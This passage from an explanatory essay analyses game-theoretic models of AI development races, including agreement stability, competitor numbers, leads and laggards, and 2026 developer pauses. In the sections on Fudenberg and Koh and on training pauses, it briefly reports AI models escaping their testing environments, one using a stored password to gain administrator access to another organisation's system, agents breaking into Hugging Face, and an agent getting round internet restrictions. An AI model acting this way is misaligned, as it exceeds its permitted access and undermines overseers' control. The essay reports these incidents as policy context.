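With V = 1.5 and p = 10%, the agreement is stable if w is below 74%. That leaves a good margin if the other side can respond at once, since w is then close to 50%. With V = 2 the limit drops to 56%, and the margin almost disappears. Once p exceeds 1 − 1/V, which is a third when V is 1.5, defecting doesn't pay even for a state sure to win any race that avoids catastrophe. (Aarne and Petrie print this last threshold as 1/V, which doesn't follow from their inequality.)

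Aarne and Petrie then ask which kind of agreement gives the first defector the smallest advantage. Under an agreement that relies only on verification, each state can see what the other is doing but remains physically able to break the rules. The alternative is to build the rules into the chips, so that they block forbidden work. If one state secretly finds a way round built-in rules, its rival's chips are still locked, whereas under verification alone the rival can start racing as soon as it detects the breach. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect verification to be more stable, unless a few hours of cheating could be decisive. If verification does fail, however, both states have large numbers of unrestricted chips ready for a very fast race.

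The model makes agreements look somewhat more stable than they are, because it treats losing to a rival as no better than a catastrophe. A state that would much rather lose than see everyone destroyed has more reason to gamble. The model also has only two players, and more players would mean more possible defectors to watch.

InfoCom reports Amodei's view that a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk, which is his argument for laws. His plan also includes embedded evaluators, outside experts with roughly the access of employees, who would shorten the time it takes to detect a broken commitment. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit them, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that neither has given the full access it promised, because companies have trade secrets to protect.

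### Can the US slow down without China?

Laws bind only the companies in their jurisdiction, so a domestic slowdown leaves China as a holdout. Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much this matters.

Amodei relies mainly on American law. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and to let the government block models whose safeguards are too weak for their capabilities. He also wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build its successors. He supports coordination with China but rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that developers can build it safely. He thinks the risks can be "very small" with the right choices.

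Lifland agrees with much of the proposed law but thinks reducing the risks to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter than that, so the US probably needs a deal with China. He would have the US pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would have the US resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

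The cap limits how far each plan can go without China. In Lifland's modelling, a 60-to-90-day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both delays are shorter than a six-month gap, so Congress could impose this rule without a deal with China. But Amodei wrote in September that "an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk, and he puts the American lead at no more than six to 12 months in most cases. A delay of a year or two is therefore possible only if the cap is much longer than the gap. If half of China's speed comes from following the US, a lead of six to 12 months could allow a delay of 12 to 24 months, but this would use up the whole US lead, which Amodei is unlikely to accept. No published estimate of the gap comes close to the many years that Lifland wants.

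The main disagreement is about how long it takes to make AI safe, and neither essay offers much evidence. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei never explains why he believes AI can be built safely. Lifland doubts that researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. Mowshowitz would also like Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. Of Amodei's three reasons against a pause, only the one about authoritarian states concerns holdouts, and a deal with China could remove it.

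Each plan has a practical weakness. Amodei would use the lead to slow down for safety while also trying to make it as large as possible, and Qian warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against slowing down. Lifland would use the lead for diplomacy. If the gap is six months and China keeps its speed, a full pause gives American negotiators six months before China catches up, and China would have a reason to prolong the talks.

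## Do more competitors make each developer less careful?

The games so far gave each developer only two choices, racing or holding back, but developers can also choose how careful to be. A developer can test a new AI system for two weeks or two months, and its choice may depend on how many rivals it has. In most formal models of AI races, a developer with more rivals takes less care. There are exceptions, and sometimes the overall risk falls even though each developer is less careful.

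### A race between skill and caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model, since extended by several others, in which n developers compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a skill level c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The developer with the highest score, c − s, wins. Complete safety therefore lowers a developer's score by one point, and μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 4, differences in skill are usually larger than anything a developer can gain by being careless. If μ is close to 0, cutting corners matters much more than skill, and nobody takes any precautions.

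Only the winner's safety affects the outcome. With probability s, the winner's AI works, which is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other developer. Otherwise there is a disaster, worth 0 to everyone. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity". At e = 0 a developer doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

How much safety they choose depends on what they know about each other.

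*Nobody knows any skill level, even their own.* All developers then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s − (1 − e)s = es, so it gains εes/μ. The cost is an extra chance ε of disaster if it wins, which comes to ε/n. Gain and cost balance when

s = μ/(en),

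and if μ is at least en, everyone chooses complete safety. Below that point, doubling the number of developers halves the safety of each. With more rivals a developer is less likely to be the one whose carelessness matters, so the extra risk weighs less in its decision, while the gain from cutting corners doesn't shrink in the same way.

*If each developer knows only its own skill level, x*, the same kind of balance gives s = x/(e(n − 1) + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Less skilled developers take bigger risks, but not big enough to overtake more skilled ones, so the most skilled developer always wins.

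*Everyone knows all the skill levels.* Only the top two developers matter in this case. Suppose the leader's skill exceeds the runner-up's by d, and the leader's safety is s. To win, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below s − d. Its expected payoff would then be about s − d, compared with (1 − e)s if it loses. The runner-up gains nothing by overtaking as long as s is no more than d/e, so the leader chooses s = d/e, again up to a maximum of 1.

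The table shows the chance of disaster as the number of developers rises from two to five, calculated from the formulas and averaged over all possible developer skill levels.

| Weight of skill (μ) | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any skill level | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% → 80% | 67% → 83% | 67% → 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% → 60% | 56% → 72% | 42% → 67% |
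| 4 | 1 | 0% → 20% | 8% → 33% | 23% → 45% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0% → 0% | 4.7% → 4.0% | 12% → 27% |

Adding three developers raises the risk in ten of the twelve cases, often by a lot. More enmity always raises the risk, and giving skill more weight always lowers it.

In every row, the risk is lowest when developers know nobody's skill, including their own, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. When each developer knows only its own skill, a disaster requires a weak winner, which means every developer must be weak. When all skill levels are public, a disaster can happen whenever the top two developers are close. If skill matters a great deal, close races are much more common than races in which everyone is weak, so public knowledge is more dangerous. Public knowledge is safer when enmity is low and skill matters little.

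### When an extra developer does no harm

If nobody knows any skill levels and μ is at least e(n + 1), everyone chooses complete safety both before and after another developer enters.

When developers know only their own skill, extra competitors can make the world safer even though each competitor is less careful. With e = 0.5, a developer with a skill level of 2 chooses complete safety against one rival but only s = 0.67 against four. However, the best of five developers is likely to be more skilled than the best of two, and more skilled winners take fewer risks. When μ is above about 3.8, the winner's greater skill outweighs the loss of care, so five developers are safer than two. With e = 1, the threshold for μ rises to about 7.3.

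With full information, a new developer raises the risk on average because it is likely to narrow the gap between the top two. But the leader's choice depends only on the runner-up, so a newcomer that ranks third or lower doesn't affect it. In this model, a new company would make Anthropic or OpenAI less careful if it drew level with them, but not if it were small and far behind the frontier.

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to the no-information case in their model, since nobody knew how hard AI was to build. Developers are now much closer to full information because they can test each other's released models within hours, although they can't see what their rivals haven't released. This is bad news if Armstrong's model is right, because with full information extra developers never lower the average risk.

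### Why contest theory seems to disagree

Economists have a standard model of competition in which each player tries less hard as the field grows. In a lottery contest, which Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take from Gordon Tullock's work of 1980, each player spends some effort x, and its chance of winning a prize of 1 equals its share of the total effort. If all n players spend the same x, a little more effort raises a player's chance of winning at a rate of (n − 1)/(n²x). Players stop adding effort when this rate equals its cost of 1, so

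x = (n − 1)/n².

Each player's effort falls from 0.25 with two players to 0.16 with five and 0.09 with ten. Total effort across all players rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and then 0.9.

The two models disagree because a player in a lottery contest pays for its effort whether it wins or loses. More rivals reduce what effort can achieve but not what it costs. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a developer's carelessness can cause harm only if that developer wins, so more rivals reduce the expected harm from its carelessness as well as the expected benefit. AI companies face both situations. They pay for chips and staff even if they lose, but their own most powerful system is a danger only if they get far enough to build it. More competitors might therefore lead each company to spend less and also take less care with what it builds.

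Whether individual or total effort matters for safety depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose each unit of effort carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. If only the winner's effort is dangerous, the risk falls from 2.5% with two developers to 1.6% with five. If everyone's effort is dangerous, it rises from 5% to 8%. Total effort also affects how soon someone builds very powerful AI, and so how much time researchers have to make it safe. Total effort is therefore the better guide for most purposes. The fall in individual effort is reassuring only if the losers' work is harmless and the danger from the winner depends on how much effort it made. Even then, a company that puts less effort into racing doesn't necessarily put more into safety.

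*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) rules out that last possibility by assuming that firms must divide scarce resources between speed and safety. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work.) When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic when it does. New rivals can therefore make the race more dangerous even if they bring no new money or chips into the industry.

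Their model also has a critical number of firms, above which firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part. Suppose AGI is worth 10 to the winner if there is no catastrophe and nothing to the others, everyone loses 30 in a catastrophe, and the chance of one is 30% whoever wins. The winner expects 7 − 9 = −2, and a firm that stays out while another wins expects −9. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but would rather build it than let another firm do so.

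Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but it makes a catastrophe more likely only when the number of firms is above the critical number. When there are fewer firms, they put enough of the extra resources into safety to make a catastrophe less likely. A limit on each company's chips could therefore increase the risk if there are only a few companies. Nobody knows the critical number for the real industry, so it's hard to say whether three to five American companies are above or below it.

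### Races in which developers copy each other

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever is doing well rather than work out the best strategy. Developers race over many rounds. In each round, careful developers pay a safety cost c and move at speed 1, while careless ones pay nothing and move at a higher speed v. Developers also share a market worth b each round in proportion to their speed, but a careless developer may be caught and earn nothing that round. The first developer to finish wins a prize B, which is shared if several finish together. A careless developer loses everything with probability p.

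In a short race, the prize matters far more than the income along the way. If everyone is careless, they all finish v times as fast but lose everything with probability p. As a group, the developers therefore do better by being careful if p is above 1 − 1/v, which is 33% when v is 1.5. That threshold is the same for any number of developers, N. But careful behaviour is likelier to spread by imitation than careless behaviour only if

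p > 1 − 1/(N × H × v),

where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. With v = 1.5, this is 78% for two developers, 94% for five and 98% for ten. Between 33% and the higher threshold, carelessness spreads although it leaves the developers worse off, and this dangerous range grows with the field.

A careful developer gets a share of the prize only if all its rivals are careful too, and that share is 1/N. If only one developer is careless, it takes the whole prize, provided it avoids disaster. A developer therefore has more to gain from being careless when it would otherwise share the prize with more rivals. At v = 1.5, if all its rivals are careful, a developer does better by being careless as long as p is below 67% with one rival, or 87% with four.

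In a long race, the prize is too distant to matter much, so developers depend mainly on their income from each round. The number of developers now matters because each pays the full safety cost out of a smaller share of the market. If careless developers are never caught, being careful benefits the group only when p is above Nc/b. With b = 6 and c = 1, that threshold is 33% for two developers and 83% for five, and with six or more, being careful never benefits the group. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking in long races, but they count only the developers' own payoffs as social welfare. A government that also counted harm to the public would want developers to be careful at much lower values of p.

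The direction of the effect in short races is more plausible than its size, because the results depend heavily on the assumption that the faster developer always wins. A developer that is only 1% faster because it is careless still takes the whole prize from its careful rivals. With five developers and v = 1.01, carelessness has the advantage until p exceeds 91%, which is hard to believe of a real industry. A careless developer that gets caught also loses only its income for that round, never the prize.

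In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) study the same race among developers with different numbers of rivals. They place developers on a network and have each one race each of its neighbours separately. If everyone has the same number of neighbours, as on a square grid, the results barely change. If a few developers have many neighbours and most have few, carelessness becomes much rarer in nearly all conditions, in both short and long races. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could therefore concentrate on the few influential developers.

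The AI industry has a few very influential companies, but it differs from the simulated populations, which had at least 100 members with about four neighbours each on average. The frontier has about a dozen companies, and most compete directly with most of the others. This looks more like the original model, in which anyone can race anyone. Every race on the network is also between two developers, so the study shows the effect of unequal connections rather than of larger races.

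### When luck decides and rivals keep secrets

In real research, a developer that is slightly behind may still win the race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) adds luck to the model by Armstrong and colleagues, with two states as the competitors. A number m, called decisiveness, sets how reliably the higher score wins. At m = 0, each state has an equal chance of winning. A lead of a tenth of a point gives a 52% chance of winning at m = 1 and a 65% chance at m = 6. As m grows without limit, the higher score becomes certain to win, as in the original model.

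Races are usually more dangerous when luck matters less, because cutting corners then helps more. Luck therefore somewhat weakens the case against extra competitors. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, both states choose complete safety if the race is random enough. A third state would presumably do the same, but the model includes only two.

Luck also changes the results on information. Races are still at least as safe when states don't know even their own skill as when they do. But full information is now more dangerous than private information only in very decisive races, above m = 6 in the plotted example. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut corners when they learn they are close. When luck plays a large part, cutting corners in a close race gains little, so the first effect is larger.

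Their historical example of dangerous secrecy is the missile race of the 1950s. The United States believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles and rushed to build its own. When it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had four. By the same argument, openness about AI capabilities may be useful early on, when nobody knows which approach will work, and more dangerous near the end, when a known method only needs more computing power. The models cover only knowledge of developers' skill, so they don't imply that developers should hide how careful they are.

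### One winner

All these races give a large prize to whoever finishes first. AI companies don't face such a sharp divide between first place and the rest today, because several sell their models at once and the lead changes often. They would face one if the first company to automate AI research could gain a permanent lead.

Sharing the prize can make developers more careful. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a promise by every developer to give part of its winnings to good causes. Winning then matters less, which has the same effect as lower enmity. If developers promise half the prize and value a donated dollar half as much as one they keep, enmity falls by a third. In the first row of the table, with full information, the risk drops from 67% to 52% with two developers and from 83% to 75% with five. If developers put no value on the donations,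 the promise has no effect on safety, because it makes winning and losing less attractive by the same proportion.

Developers are less careful when they share the danger. In one version of the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the loser also runs risky tests, so overall safety depends on both states. If the loser's care counts as much as the winner's, enmity is 1 and neither state knows its skill, each chooses half as much safety as it would if only the winner's AI could cause a disaster (unless it would have had more than enough reason to choose complete safety in that case). This is because neither gets the full benefit of its own caution. With five developers, each would presumably get a still smaller share of that benefit, so an extra competitor looks worse than it does when the danger comes only from the winner.

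### Safety that costs speed

Some precautions don't slow a developer down, or even make its product better. A model that follows instructions reliably, for example, is both safer and easier to sell. Developers have no reason to drop such precautions however many rivals they have, so competition mainly threatens the precautions that take time, such as long tests before release.

Developers can also share the cost of some safety work. In *Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025), shared investments in safety become more valuable as more developers take part, and a well-designed scheme can make cooperating the better choice whatever the others do. An extra developer would then contribute to the shared work. This applies to research that everyone can use, like the best-shot goods described earlier, but not to a three-month delay, because a developer can't delay on a rival's behalf.

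### One decision

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each developer chooses its level of safety once, without seeing what the others choose. Real developers choose again with each new AI system, but being able to respond to each other doesn't always help. Han and colleagues include a strategy of being careful until a rival is careless. In short races, the risk of disaster must be just as high for this strategy to spread as for unconditional care, because a careless rival wins before the response can make a difference. In long races, the strategy does better than unconditional care when careless developers are rarely caught, but a single careless developer is enough to make everyone who follows it careless.

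Rivals' responses to each other can also favour safety. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that can convincingly commit to moving more slowly leads its rivals to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. However, the laboratory race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that people may not respond as the models assume. Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that can watch each other and stop for good. They note that their argument for why firms eventually stop extends to more than two firms, provided that everyone sees immediately when a firm stops.

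## Does a comfortable lead make a developer more willing to hold back?

A developer that is six months ahead could spend three months on extra testing and still finish first, which a laggard can't do, so the developer with the longest lead should find it easiest to hold back. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that knows its rivals' skill chooses a level of safety in proportion to its lead. The opposing argument is that the leader has the most to lose, because being ahead brings in customers every month, and a leader that slows down loses some of them to rivals that haven't.

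Each argument fits a different kind of race. If the race has a finish line and a single prize, winning by a day is as good as winning by a year, so the leader loses nothing by using the rest of its lead for safety. If the race has no finish line, every month of lead earns money, and the leader has to weigh that money against the danger.

### A race against safety

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, analyse a race without a finish line. Each of two firms chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and can change its speed at any time. A firm's capability is the total of its past progress, so a lead of 0.1 is what a firm gains in 0.1 units of time at full speed. Safety, meaning the level of capability that researchers and institutions can handle, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. (The letter g stood for a gap in months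 earlier. Here it is a speed.)

A disaster can happen only when the more capable firm is above the safety line. It can then happen at any moment, and its likelihood stays the same or grows as that firm moves further ahead of safety. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pausing above the line doesn't remove the danger at once, because existing AI stays dangerous until safety catches up.

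Before any disaster, a firm with capability A and a rival with capability B earns profit at the rate

e^(αA − βB), with α > β > 0.

A firm's profit therefore rises with its own progress at rate α and falls with its rival's progress at rate β. Firms care only about profit and discount future profit at rate r. If they also cared about harm to the public, they would hold back more readily.

"Pacing" here means moving along the safety line at speed g. Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", λ, to compare pacing with racing when the danger grows over time. λ is the constant rate of disaster at which racing forever from the safety line would be worth as much as it is under the growing danger.

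Suppose α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 and r = 3, and both firms are on the line. If both pace forever, their profits grow at a rate of g(α − β) = 0.5, and each unit of current profit is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4. If both race forever, their profits grow at a rate of 1 until disaster, and each unit is worth 1/(3 − 1 + λ). Racing is worth more when λ is below 0.5, or in general below (1 − g)(α − β). Pacing can't last then, because a firm that races gets at least the racing payoff whatever its rival does. Threatening to race forever after any breach doesn't help, since both firms would rather race.

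The cutoff is higher, at (1 − g)α, for a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing. Slowing from 1 to g reduces the leader's profit growth by (1 − g)α, which is 1 in the example. If both firms slow down, each loses only 0.5 on net, because its rival's slower progress offsets part of the loss.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Both race, and lasting pacing is impossible |
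| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing whatever happens is not |

If one unit of time is ten years, a firm's own progress raises its profit by about 20% a year, and the cutoffs are disaster rates of 5% and 10% a year. The cutoffs are much higher in a booming industry. If a year of its own progress doubled a firm's profit and β were half of α, the cutoffs would be about 17% and 35% a year, so firms that care only about profit would not hold back until they saw great danger. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, to 0.2 and 0.4 at g = 0.8 in the original example.

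### Why the leader waits

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races until it catches up. This adds no danger, because the danger depends only on the more capable firm's position. The leader meanwhile moves along the safety line, or pauses if it is above the line. Once the firms are level and safety has caught up, both pace permanently. The leader loses its whole lead, but its rival then has an equal incentive to stay on the line.

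Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, which is between the two cutoffs. The leader is on the safety line and 0.1 ahead. If it slows to the speed of safety, its rival catches up after 0.1/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2 units of time. Whether slowing down benefits the leader depends on what the rival does next. The last payoff below follows from the same formulas.

| Leader | Rival | Payoff per unit of the leader's initial profit |
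|---|---|---|
| Races throughout | Races throughout | 0.3448 |
| Slows until the rival is level, then races | Races throughout | 0.3396 |
| Slows until the rival is level, then paces | Races until level, then paces | 0.3699 |

Against a rival that always races, the slowdown gives the leader a short period of safety but loses it the lead, so it is better to race from the start. But the leader loses only about 1.5% by slowing down against such a rival, and gains about 7% if the rival will pace after drawing level. With these numbers, the leader should slow down if it sees more than a 17% chance that its rival will pace.

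A longer lead makes waiting less attractive to the leader, the opposite of what the comfortable-lead argument suggests. In the example, the leader's profit stays flat while it waits, because its own slow progress only just offsets its rival's fast progress. Its profit grows again once both firms pace, but a longer lead delays that point. By the paper's formulas, waiting is worse than racing forever once the lead exceeds about 0.29 units, or nearly three years if a unit is ten years. Above the upper cutoff, waiting is better than racing forever however long the lead is.

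Being close to safety does make a leader more willing to hold back. If safety is far behind, a pause has to last a long time, and the leader runs a risk and forgoes growth throughout. It then prefers to keep racing and enjoy its lead while it can. This is troubling, because firms stop trying to be safe when they are furthest from it. In the example, even two firms that are level give up on waiting once they are about 0.65 ahead of safety, when a pause would have to last 1.3 units of time.

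The model has only two firms. With three, a leader that waits would have to expect both followers to slow down when they arrive, because a single follower that didn't would push the frontier back above the safety line. The model also fixes the pace of safety research, so a leader can't use its lead to speed that research up, which is what many people mean by using a lead for safety. If it could, waiting would be more attractive than it is in the model.

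### Progress that rivals can't see

Developers use new AI systems internally before releasing them, so another version of the model assumes that a firm's progress becomes visible to its rival only after a lag L. A firm that secretly starts racing gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can respond, and keeps that lead even if its rival then races too. Between the two cutoffs, firms can sustain pacing only if L is no longer than a limit L*. Below the lower cutoff they can't sustain it however short the lag, and above the upper cutoff they can sustain it however long the lag.

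With the same values for α, β, g and r, a unit of ten years and a constant disaster rate above the safety line, the formula for L* gives these limits:

| Disaster rate per year above the safety line | 5% | 6% | 7% | 8% | 9% | 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest lag that pacing survives | None | 11 months | 2 years | 3.5 years | 6 years | Any |

If everything, including disasters, happened ten times as fast, each of these lags would be a tenth as long. The pattern is more reliable than the numbers. Even a short lag makes restraint fail when the danger only just justifies it, but firms can tolerate more secrecy when the danger is greater.

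Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through an embedded evaluator such as METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The version of their analysis with lags assumes that an AI model earns nothing and endangers nobody until its release, but the second assumption is already false. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* describes tests in which four of Anthropic's AI models escaped their testing environments and got into real computer systems. One, an early version, used a stored password to gain administrator access to another organisation's system.

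Faster detection isn't always better, either. In *Racing to Ruin*, the companion paper in which stopping is permanent, Fudenberg and Koh find that each firm would like to stop only after confirming that its rival has stopped. When the firms trust each other only moderately, somewhat faster detection reduces the loss from waiting for that confirmation, which can eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop immediately. Much faster detection restores it.

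### Anthropic's policy on pausing

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, said at the World Economic Forum that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. A month later Anthropic made its promises depend on what its rivals did.

Its earlier promise was about safety alone. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy of 2023 committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. (People disagree about how firm such promises were. A commenter under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* concedes that an earlier text on commitments of this kind wasn't explicit about pausing alone, but thinks that it would be odd to read it any other way.)

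Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, includes an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors". If Anthropic lacks a significant lead, it no longer promises to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive explaining that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The appendix remains in version 3.4, dated 8 July.

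This makes the comfortable-lead argument company policy. Its weakness is that the condition for a pause, a significant lead, will seldom be met if US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei says. Each company near the front can then say that its lead is too small for it to pause.

Anthropic may nevertheless have had such a lead when the policy changed. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post that is very critical of the company, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June. He thought the delay had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Outsiders couldn't have seen that lead in February, since Anthropic announced Mythos only in April. Even in May, Epoch AI's table had OpenAI narrowly first and Claude Opus 4.7 third.

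If Amodei's account is right, Mythos is the best example from 2026 of a leader using its lead to be cautious. Anthropic gave up sales by going four months without a general release, but it could still use the model in its own research, so the delay may not have slowed development at all.

### The training pauses

OpenAI paused training in August and again in September, both times after an incident involving its AI agents. In July, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in the training that prepares its models for release, and a hold on its largest planned training run that lasted until 28 August. In late September, OpenAI paused further work on its most capable models after an agent got round restrictions on internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models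 after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

OpenAI had no comfortable lead at the time. On Artificial Analysis's table of 27 October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was one point behind Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released on 22 September. The pauses suggest that an alarming incident can make a developer hold back even when it has no comfortable lead. They provide little evidence of what a developer would do without such an incident.

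Anthropic's delay is a better test, because Amodei says no incident prompted it. When the company disclosed the delay to investors on 26 October, its best public model was at most narrowly ahead of OpenAI's. A month later, Claude Fable 5.2 had put Anthropic first on the same index. The company therefore held back while at the front, but without the kind of lead its February policy seems to require.

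The delay applies to pretraining, the long first stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic moved the start from November to January, and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that it will wait longer if its safeguards aren't good enough by then. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. In terms of Fudenberg and Koh's model, moving these staff would both slow the leader down and speed safety up, so it may matter more than the six-week delay.

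Anthropic is also testing a rule that, for the first 14 days after training a new frontier model, it won't use that model to improve the capabilities of later ones. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei presents all these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

### How much of its lead did Anthropic spend?

In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. If Anthropic is three months ahead, six weeks is half of its lead. The company warned investors in its prospectus that pauses like this could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. This is the argument that a leader has the most to lose from pausing.

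The effect on danger looks much smaller, since Lifland's median estimate is that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. In the same modelling, the 14-day rule would cause longer delays if Anthropic followed it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research. The median delay would be about two weeks for the full automation of that research and about four weeks for the automation of nearly all white-collar work.

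Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things, so both could be right. A company that postpones a training run but keeps doing research can use what it learns in the later run. The next Claude might come out six weeks late but be better than it would have been on schedule. Anthropic would then lose some sales but little of its technical lead. The delay would hurt Anthropic less than Amodei suggests, but it would also do less to slow AI down.

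Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement. But index funds had to buy the stock that day because it was joining a set of global share indexes, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was a response to the news.

### What rivals did meanwhile

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models in November, during the delay. According to Freedom Bunker, Google claims that its Gemini 4 Neon ranks first on an index of coding agents, and Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement (AI improving its own successors). Anthropic has since paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

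These releases don't show that rivals refused to follow Anthropic, because companies train a model well before they release it, and most of the work on these ones must have come before Amodei's announcement on 30 November. A response would show up as a rival postponing its next training run or bringing it forward, and neither would be visible yet. On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI published a statement in which it said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked other frontier companies to commit to the same. According to Tech Trenches, the statement has no numerical threshold, timetable or means of enforcement.

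RogerDearnaley, commenting under StanislavKrym's post, suggests that Anthropic felt able to wait because safety problems had already slowed OpenAI by about as much this autumn, and Chinese companies were falling behind as distillation became harder. If so, Anthropic held back because it would lose little ground by waiting, which supports the comfortable-lead argument. But this is one reader's guess about the company's motives, and Amodei's stated reason is that the next model needed better security and alignment.

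### Can anyone check?

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. The company also decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough. The author still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post expects that an employee would speak out if the company were using the delay to hide that it was racing ahead. Both are reasons to believe the delay is real, but a rival can't learn from either one how much slower Anthropic is going.

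Outsiders can't check the 14-day rule either. It exempts safety and security work, and Anthropic decides what qualifies. Tech Trenches says that Amodei's essay raises the possibility of an evaluator judging this, but doesn't say that anyone checks the 14 days or publishes a record of how Anthropic uses the new model.

Amodei accepts part of this criticism. He writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and wants the law to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company. METR has already worked inside Anthropic, but it left on 29 October, before the month training was due to start.

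## Why would a developer that is behind agree to hold back?

A developer that is behind gives up its chance of taking the lead if it holds back, whereas the leader risks losing its lead. In the toy example at the start, the likely loser of a slow race was tempted to race alone at much higher levels of danger than the likely winner was.

A laggard is more tempted to cut corners because it has less to lose. Suppose again that first place is worth 10, second place 2 and a catastrophe nothing. A laggard that is sure to come second if it works carefully gets 2. If cutting corners gives it a 30% chance of coming first, a 50% chance of coming second and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, its expected payoff is 4. A leader that is sure to win if it works carefully already gets 10, so it has nothing to gain from the same gamble.

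A freeze also keeps the trailing developer behind for as long as the agreement lasts. China has objected on similar grounds to joining nuclear talks with the United States and Russia, which have far larger arsenals.

A developer that is behind may agree to a freeze because the leader would have to stop too. If the laggard expects the gap to grow, perhaps because the leader is starting to automate its research, it may prefer to keep the gap at its current size. A catastrophe would also harm the laggard, whoever caused it. If the leader is more likely to build the dangerous system first, the laggard shares the danger of the race but has little chance of winning it.

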